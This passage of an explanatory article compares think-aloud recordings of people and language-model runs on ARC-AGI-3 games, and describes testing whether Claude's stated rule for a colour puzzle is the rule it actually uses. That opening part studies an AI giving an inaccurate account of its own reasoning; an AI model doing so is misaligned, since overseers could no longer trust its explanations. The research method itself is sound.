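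A better way to test a stated rule is to ask a new question on which it and the intended rule give different answers. For the puzzle about the middle colour, researchers could change which digit stands for which colour. Claude's stated rule would then often give the wrong colour, while the intended rule would still work. If Claude kept giving the middle colour, it probably wasn't using the rule it stated.

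### Thinking aloud

People can also describe their thoughts while they work, which leaves less time to invent a justification. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues released recordings of 64 people who talked as they played the ARC-AGI-3 games, where players have to discover the rules for themselves. The set contains 144 successful runs with nearly 137,000 actions. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and gave up the idea when it didn't work.

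The researchers compared these runs with 119 successful runs by language models whose harnesses helped them remember and plan.

| What the records contain | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a comparison to something outside the game | 26% | 22% |
| Runs with a rough description of a rule, without exact details | 50% | 14% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a specific idea | 49% | 49% |
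| Information-seeking actions that explored without a specific idea | 41% | 11% |
| Wrong conclusions about the rules, per run | 0.1 | 5.0 |

People and models tested ideas equally often, but people seem to have explored more freely and accepted a rougher understanding. Both differences could come partly from how their behavior was recorded. One harness has the model write its understanding of the game as a runnable program, which leaves little room for rough descriptions. Also, 36 percent of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes, which may have included free exploration.

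The last row is the most misleading. Models recorded about 50 times as many wrong conclusions per run as people did, but Liu and colleagues point out that models also wrote down their beliefs in far more detail. If a player silently believes something false and later drops the idea, the recording doesn't show it. People and models corrected their recorded wrong conclusions at similar rates, 11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for models.

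The recordings also include only completed games, played by people who had first beaten a practice game. In ARC Prize's own data, most plays of these games ended before the last level. Talking may change how people play. Players were asked to prioritize detailed commentary over speed, and got a reminder to keep talking if they were silent for about ten seconds. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling. When the researchers checked 100 labels marking when players had first understood a rule, they found 97 correct.

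The same method would suit composed questions. If people talked while they solved AgentCoMa items, researchers could hear whether they noticed the everyday choice before they started to calculate, or only after a first total looked wrong. The researchers would need to include recordings of people who got the answer wrong, to learn whether people fail at the same point as models.
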